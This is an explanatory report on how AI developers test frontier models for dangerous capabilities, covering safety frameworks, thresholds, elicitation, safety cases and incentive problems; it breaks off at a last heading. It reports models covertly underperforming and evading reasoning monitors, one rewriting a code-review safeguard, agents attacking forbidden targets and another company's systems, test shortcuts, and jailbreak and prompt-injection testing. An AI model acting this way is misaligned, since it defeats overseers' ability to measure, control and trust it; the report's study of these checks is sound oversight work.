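# Industry-led testing of AI systems for risk, and its limits as a safeguard

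## What industry-led testing is and how it began

Industry-led testing is the practice of artificial intelligence companies checking their own systems for danger. A company trains a model, and its staff, or people it has hired, test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The company then decides whether the model is safe enough to use and release, and what protections it needs.

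Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one such exercise in October 2024 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Newton Cheng ran cybersecurity testing for its Frontier Red Team (a red team is a group whose job is to attack its own side's systems). He launched a thousand copies of an AI program and instructed each to hack into a simulated computer or website and steal data. Cheng watched one copy search source code for a weakness, and within minutes it reported success. The team ran thousands of tests that month to learn how good Anthropic's latest model was at very dangerous tasks. Anthropic had just publicly promised to delay the release of any model that came close to certain abilities in such tests, such as giving significant help with a biological or chemical weapon, until it had fixes in place.

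The model, the targets, the scoring and the promise were all Anthropic's. Testing is industry-led when developers run it, commission it or set its rules, alone or through a joint industry body. A developer is a company that trains AI models, and the ones that matter most here are the frontier developers, the few with the most capable models. Governments also test models, through public institutes that have no product to sell. Outside assessors (third-party evaluators or auditors) are people or organisations that examine a developer's models or practices without belonging to the developer.

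The line between outside assessment and industry-led testing is not clear, and who chooses the questions, the time allowed and the date of publication is a better guide to independence than whose name is on the report. The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of leading developers, lists three jobs that outside assessors can do for its members. They can confirm the developer's own tests, investigate the same question with methods they choose themselves, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An assessor who only supplies expertise and staff is doing industry-led testing. Even assessors who choose their own methods may work on the developer's terms. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in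 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model named Astra before its public release, but got four. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more.

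### The basic terms

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could do something that would enable serious harm. Cheng's simulated break-ins are one form. For biology, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in several ways. It ran uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help. It also measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory questions.

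All such tests depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show the most it can do. METR, a nonprofit assessor, searches for the prompts that produce the best performance, gives the model useful tools and sometimes trains it further on the task. *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) explains that if a model with all this help still comes nowhere near a dangerous ability, METR can be fairly confident that the released version will not manage it either. The inference fails if the testers did not try hard enough, because a dangerous model could then get the same result as a harmless one.

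Other tests measure what a model tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety evaluation" only for these. In its example, a user innocently asks for the right dose of a drug, and the test checks whether the model responds well, since a wrong answer could hurt someone. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by an international group of experts, the term also covers tests of a model's capabilities and vulnerabilities. A developer's statement that a model "passed its safety evaluations" can therefore mean different things.

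A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk a model poses at a given level of ability, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users or limiting who has access. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI has committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

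Because companies word their thresholds differently, two of them could run the same test, get the same result and have different obligations to the public. Microsoft's "High" level, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers help to a medium-skilled person in developing *and delivering* a known weapon. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen but was no help in spreading it would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold but not that part of Microsoft's.

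Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for, where their thresholds lie and what they will do when a model reaches one. They report a particular model's test results in a system card, which they publish with the model. NPR found that details of how a developer reached those results can be scant.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations, often months before any customer sees them. A test completed just before public launch comes too late to cover this period. OpenAI's framework partly addresses the problem by requiring safeguards at its higher "Critical" threshold while a model is still under development, whatever the company's plans for release. High-stakes deployment is any use of a system, inside or outside the company, where failure or misuse could cause severe or irreversible harm.

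Finally, a decision about a model is "evidence-based" when it rests on measured behaviour rather than assumption. Before Cheng ran his thousand copies, Anthropic's staff could only guess how well the new model would hack; afterwards they could count the break-ins. A decision can be evidence-based even if the evidence is weak. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests, and it acknowledges that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

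Lawmakers want the same evidence because they face a dilemma, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify*. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave society exposed. Measurements from inside the companies are one way to resolve this dilemma, provided somebody can check them.

### From pledges to published frameworks

In July and September 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from 15 leading AI companies. Henshall reports that these included testing whether new models could make copies of themselves. At a summit in Britain that November, governments including those of the United States and China declared that developers of the most powerful systems were responsible for ensuring those systems' safety, including through testing.

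A pledge to test does not commit a company to any particular response if the result is bad. Safety frameworks were an attempt to add that commitment. Under such a framework, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have stated protections in place before it continues. METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year.

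Some companies accepted the idea sooner than others. By March 2024, OpenAI had published its own plan, and the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had said that his company would soon follow. But the leaders of Meta and of Cohere, a Canadian developer, regarded the risks in question as far-fetched. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Meta and Cohere have both since published frameworks.

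In December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number was still twelve in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the documents. Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitment were not among the twelve. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no framework for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

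Even twelve is a generous count, because METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents at the end of 2025, and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere's framework deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory output, rather than the catastrophes that the Seoul companies had in mind.

Although the number has not changed, companies have kept revising the texts. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone. Some places now also require publication by law. California has required frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, as Anthropic noted in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American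 and European deadlines approached. Companies also continue to make voluntary pledges. Six signed a White House accord in September 2026, and in December several developers signed ten principles that a British foundation had drafted, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

No mainland Chinese company is among the twelve. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety-test results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so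 the number is evidence only about disclosure. It does show that the phrase "industry-led testing" usually describes a small part of the industry.

### Who does the testing

This report refers most often to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, each of which has teams that test its own models. The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on how its member companies carry out their frameworks. According to the Forum, internal teams first assess what a model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, they then assess whether the safeguards work well enough to go ahead. The Forum says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" this internal work. It also acknowledges that the field has no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes results hard to compare.

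METR is probably the best-known outside assessor. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests. It specialises in testing whether models can carry out long, complex tasks without human oversight. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and some free computing power. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In 2024 its policy director, Chris Painter, described its work with companies as closer to a research collaboration than to external oversight.

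Apollo Research, a British organisation, also tests models for developers. By late 2024, both it and METR had examined Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, but Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) objected in *HELM Safety* that the wider research community could not corroborate the results. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit research group Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for assessors.

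Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing advanced AI. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, published results for five models in 2024 without naming them, so readers could not tell which models had the weaknesses it found. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and relied on developers to volunteer. Under its partnership with Scale AI, a private company, developers could put their models through new tests and choose whether to share the results with the government, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now carries out federal evaluations. People in the industry doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine the newest systems properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May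 Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have a stake in the matter, since three of the largest developers are planning a standards body outside government control.

Few people dispute that someone should test AI systems before the stakes become high. The World Internet Conference's group, which included contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, wants dangerous-capability tests before deployment, and thresholds fixed in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It is harder to say how much a good result proves. Stosz told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results about anything beyond the settings of the test. Both may well be right,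 and a developer deciding on a release also has a commercial interest in how its results are interpreted, so it is unclear how far its own tests can justify high-stakes deployment.

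## How a developer gets from test results to a release decision

A release decision requires a judgement about harm, which a test score alone does not provide. The process has eight steps. Developers describe a route to harm, set a threshold, choose tests that stand in for the harm, draw out the model's full ability, test the safeguards, judge the remaining risk, decide whether to release the model, and publish. Each step depends on an assumption, and if any one is false, the final result may be worth little, however careful the developer was elsewhere.

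OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of these steps in enough detail to follow them, so Astra is the main example here.

### From a route to harm to a score

In biology, OpenAI starts with the case of a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. It thinks the main obstacle for such a person is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (know-how gained by doing a procedure) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis. If the main obstacle is something else, such as buying the materials, then a model's score on laboratory questions is a poor measure of the danger.

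The developer then sets thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level means meaningful help to novices, which no test measures directly, so OpenAI picks a score on each test that will count as a sign of it. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Astra scored 55.78%. This threshold assumes that a model that beats experts on written questions would also be useful to a beginner in a laboratory, which is plausible but is a separate claim. For the higher "Critical" level, which concerns experts and novel pathogens, OpenAI set most of its thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult.

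The tests are stand-ins, because no developer would let a model build a weapon to find out whether it can. In one test, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry a receptor protein from one of 35 mammals. OpenAI assumes that a model that does badly on this test lacks the ability to design a dangerous virus.

Stand-in tests can fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI retired one that required the model to pick out working proteins from sets of five, partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred that each set held exactly one, and a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI retired another because it scored DNA designs against a second model's predictions, so a high score could have come from copying the second model's mistakes.

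When developers try to elicit a model's full capabilities, the result can depend on how they count refusals. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. With this adjustment, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, instead of two. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the count, which would give a different score. OpenAI also tests "helpful-only" versions of a model, which it has trained to comply with requests that the public version refuses.

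A developer that relies on test results has to assume that the model tried to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. This is evidence that Astra can underperform covertly, but not that it would do so without being told to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably.

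### The kinds of test

Developers rarely rely on one kind of test. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 already listed uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming, virology question sets, and a test of whether the model could get around the screening of DNA orders. As models have become able to work as agents, taking many steps with software tools on their own, developers have added tests of long tasks and of behaviour.

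| Kind of test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and reasoning on paper | Astra's 322 virology questions |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether skilled people can get dangerous help from a model | Biologists probing Claude Opus 4 |
| Long computer task | What an agent can finish without human help | Astra attacking a browser for 29 hours |
| Uplift trial | How much better people do a risky task with the model | Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trials |
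| Safeguard test | How often attackers get past refusals and filters | Four outside firms attacking Astra's protections |
| Alignment test | Whether a model stays within its limits when breaking them would help it | Forbidden targets planted beside a hard hacking problem |
| Monitoring of internal use | What a model does in the company's own work | Automated review of staff coding sessions |

Some of these tests can show that a danger exists. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find unknown flaws and break in, with no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the core of an operating system with extra defences within 12 hours. The experts confirmed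 the attacks, which established that Astra could break into well-protected software.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success, which proves that the model can do the task. The failure shows only that it did not do the task with those tools in that amount of time. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These findings do not contradict those of OpenAI's experts, but if they had been the only results, Astra might have looked a good deal safer than it was.

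High scores can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen much of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra still did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

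Safeguard tests and alignment tests can also reveal a danger, for example when someone gets past the filters. But developers usually cite these tests when the tests find no danger, which doesn't prove that there is none.

### What a clean result is worth

How much reassurance does a clean result give? Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time, and that a developer runs n trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is

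(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n runs would all be clean only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. By the same calculation, a developer would need three million runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

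In one test large enough to be interesting here, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to its models, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace, and graded the results with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged nothing at the gravest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader plan against the user's intentions. By the same rule, the upper bound on the rate of such events is about 55 per million tasks. One level down, where a reasonable user would strongly object to what the model did, the monitor flagged 34 tasks, or about 630 per million. In one of them, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Astra's predecessor, Sol, had 73 flags on the same tasks, so Astra was clearly better on this measure.

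The calculation rests on three doubtful assumptions: that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the grader notices every failure.

The grader's effect is the easiest to quantify. If it catches only a fraction r of failures, the ceiling rises from 3/n to 3/(nr), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the ceiling. On one set of software tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring caught less than half of the deliberate underperformance that OpenAI had asked for, and 2.1% of it when OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. A grader with that 2.1% detection rate would make the ceiling nearly fifty times as high. Other kinds of misbehaviour are much easier to detect, so no single correction fits every test.

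Runs are not independent when a developer repeats the same task. Fifty tasks with three attempts each make 150 runs, but if the model always behaves the same way on a given task, there are only 50 independent trials, and the ceiling is 6% instead of 2%.

One failure in real use can also lead to others, because a person who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, can reuse it and post it online. Attackers keep trying, so an average failure rate over ordinary prompts does not show how often they will succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attack, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for Sol.

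Finally, the tests may not look like real use. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest problems from a hacking test called ExploitGym and planted two easier targets nearby that it had no permission to attack. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI warned that the result is limited evidence of how Astra would behave on other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in a differently designed simulation. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

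### From safeguards to a decision

Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer tests whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI attacked Astra with a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while Sol refused 59%. The test left out the public model's filters, which would have to catch the rest. OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks with the model's safeguards on. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The searches found new ways to get help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policy and leave the model capable enough to be useful.

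This reasoning assumes that real attackers will do no better than the testers. OpenAI's own red team had big advantages, such as access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, but the public has more people and more time. The biology protections were also incomplete, since Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The requests it didn't refuse may differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

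Then people have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. To allow release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. No failure rate or expected number of deaths defines "sufficiently", so reasonable people could disagree about the same jailbreak results. The decision to release is also evidence of safety only if the leaders would have refused had the results been worse. OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, so a refusal is at least possible.

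Publication is the last step, and it is useful only if readers can check the developer's reasoning from the published material. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards is a summary that omits details an attacker could use. Six days after release, the company also revised the system card to add a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. It was right to make these changes, but readers who relied on the card on the first day had a less accurate document.

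### Anthropic and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

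Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. These two judgments need very different evidence. A developer can treat a threshold as reached, and apply the safeguards, simply because it cannot rule out that the model is dangerous. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, under an earlier version of its policy. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it again assumed CB-1 capabilities and used the same chemical and biological protections as for Claude Opus 5. If this assumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary refusals.

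Concluding that a model has *not* reached CB-2 is harder, because it depends on tests failing to find something. In its system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said its finding that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

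A model can do that and still fall short of the threshold because of how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the policy used to describe CB-2 as assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 instead requires that the model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that greatly helps a competent team without being able to replace its best scientist seems to fit the old description better than the new one.

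Anthropic's tests leave much of this decision to judgement. MCNAIR noted how heavily the finding on Mythos 5.1 depended on tests that people have to run. As far as it knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Tests with human experts can examine things that a question set cannot, but they are slow and hard to repeat, and by the arithmetic above, a handful of negative results leaves a very high ceiling. Anthropic has also deliberately given judgement a larger role in its policy. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, says the version adopted in February 2026 places less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall risk assessments.

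An overall assessment can use evidence that a threshold leaves out, but it can also build on an earlier mistake. Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be very low partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to be very low risk. If it was wrong about Fable 5, it may also be wrong about Opus 5. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations revealed something that its alignment tests had not.

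### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

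On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this view the night before, based on early test results and expert opinion. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

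OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Besides acting as a safeguard, the monitoring provides evidence of what the model does when people give it real tasks.

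OpenAI also restricted training in response to an incident rather than a test result. After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

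On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. It cited the attacks on the browser and the operating system, and two unknown flaws that Astra had found and used during the refreshed version of ExploitBench. OpenAI concluded that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across "many" well-protected systems, which is one of the two ways to meet the definition of Critical, but the attacks it cited covered only a few. The decision therefore relied partly on OpenAI's judgement, and the company chose the more cautious classification.

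OpenAI released Astra two days later. Because of the Critical finding, it had limited access to the model's full cyber abilities, first to a small group of testers and then also to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On a set of tasks that involved writing trial attacks, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI also extended a version of its internal monitoring, which can pause or end a task, to cover ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

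The hardest judgement was whether to release Astra despite the limits of monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning when someone pushes them to. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol, leaves out more incriminating detail, and has much more control over what it writes. OpenAI released it anyway because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

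The weak point in this argument is that a model able to hide its intentions from a monitor can also make itself look good in an alignment test, so the worse the monitoring gets, the less the alignment results can make up for it. OpenAI had some evidence that eases this concern. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of the sabotage in several tests, and Astra seemed unable to hide any reasoning that a hard task required. OpenAI's production monitoring did less well, sometimes giving sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. On balance, the case for release looks reasonable for harms that leave obvious traces, but much weaker for subtle ones. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond "a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gave no figure for the limit.

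### Writing the argument down

A safety case would put reasoning like this in a form that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

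Such a case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For Astra, the main claim might be that releasing it will not lead to severe cyber harm. This would need at least three supporting claims:

- Malicious users cannot get at the model's most dangerous abilities. (The evidence is the jailbreak tests and the access limits.)
- The model rarely takes harmful actions on its own. (The evidence is the planted targets and the 54,218 replayed tasks.)
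- When it does, monitoring stops it in time. (The evidence is the tests of the monitors.)

Writing the argument as a safety case makes it easier to see how the claims relate to one another. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one case of misbehaviour in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed failure in 100,000 tasks, but this works only if the monitor's misses are independent of where the model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves mainly in ways the monitor can't detect, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. A developer can report both test results in a system card without mentioning the multiplication, but a safety case that relies on it has to include a justification for it.

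In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before large training runs continue. This would go further than testing a finished model, though the early frameworks that METR compared already planned for tests during training. In August, OpenAI had held back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment, then restarted it once its new requirements were in place. With a safety case, the company would have to explain in writing why that evidence was enough. This would be harder than writing a safety case for a release because the final model would not exist yet. The argument would have to rest on tests of earlier versions and on how well the training environment would contain a model more capable than expected.

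## Arguments for and against letting developers test their own systems

A safety case makes a developer's reasoning easier to challenge, but the developer still chooses the tests behind it, decides how much effort to put into them and judges whether the results are good enough. There are good reasons to give developers much of this work. But a company's incentives can lead to weak tests even when it does the work honestly.

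### What developers can do that outsiders can't

The biggest advantage of letting developers test their own systems is their access to the model's weights, the records of its training and versions of it that never refuse requests. A developer can run a test halfway through training, when it can still change the model and few people outside the company know the model exists. If a result looks odd, its staff can search the training data for the test questions or examine the model's internal activity. An outsider who has only the public product often can't tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a filter blocked its answer.

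Developers also have computing power and people who know how to use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case where this mattered. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it further to find out whether a malicious user could get it to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the big developers could run such an experiment, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the work. The review took several weeks and changed the final training process. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

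Sharing can also be dangerous. A version of a model that answers every question about pathogens could help a terrorist, and each extra organisation with access is another place to steal it from. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for much deeper outside scrutiny than developers now accept, but agree that many safety details are legitimately confidential. Another critic, Gallagher, wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep pace.

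These advantages show that developers have to take part in testing, but not that they should make the final decision. They can share some of their access with outsiders. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read its reasoning directly. Lending outsiders thousands of chips for a month is harder. The case for testing by developers is therefore strongest for experiments that need a lot of computing power and for tests during training. It is much weaker for the final judgement, since deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes no special hardware.

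### How incentives can weaken a test

Critics often complain that companies are marking their own homework. This complaint combines several problems that have different solutions, and most of these problems can arise even when companies act in good faith.

The most obvious argument against letting developers test their own systems is that they gain from a pass. A pass lets the company sell its model, while a fail can mean delay or expensive safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. He was explaining why the company had dropped its binding commitments, so his account also defended the change, but he was well placed to know about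 the pressure. It probably matters most when a result is ambiguous. Staff have more reason to look for a bug in the test after a bad result than after a good one, so the errors that remain can mostly favor a pass even if everyone is honest.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two developers would both prefer that each spend an extra month on testing. If only one does, it loses customers to the other, so both skip the month. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the lost returns. In 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Even a company whose leaders care only about safety might hurry if they believe a more careless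 rival would otherwise take the lead. An agreement that bound every competitor might solve this problem, but replacing a company's leaders would not.

A third problem is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Let B be what the developer gains from release, p the probability of a catastrophe, H the total harm and s the share of the harm that the developer would bear. A developer that counted only its own gains and losses would release the model whenever

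B > p × s × H

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $1 billion to a company, and that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage but could cost the company at most $50 billion, because it would then be bankrupt. The company would accept a probability of catastrophe of up to 2%. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would accept only 0.1%. This example is a little unfair to developers, whose leaders may care about strangers and whose customers get benefits beyond what they pay for. But it shows a limit of better testing, because the company could know the exact risk, report it truthfully and still release a model that the people exposed to it would have rejected.

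Developers also have discretion over the test itself. OpenAI's experts needed 29 hours to get a working browser attack out of Astra, so a team that stopped after a day would have recorded that the model couldn't produce one. Developers also choose which dangers to measure, and the easiest ones to measure tend to get the most attention. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. Finally, developers interpret their own rules. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to coding models.

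Finally, a company can keep an unfavourable result to itself. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote standard legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Unlike the other problems, withholding a result is usually deliberate. But lawyers who give this advice are doing their job, and a company that follows it may never run the tests that could produce bad results.

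### What a weaker test costs

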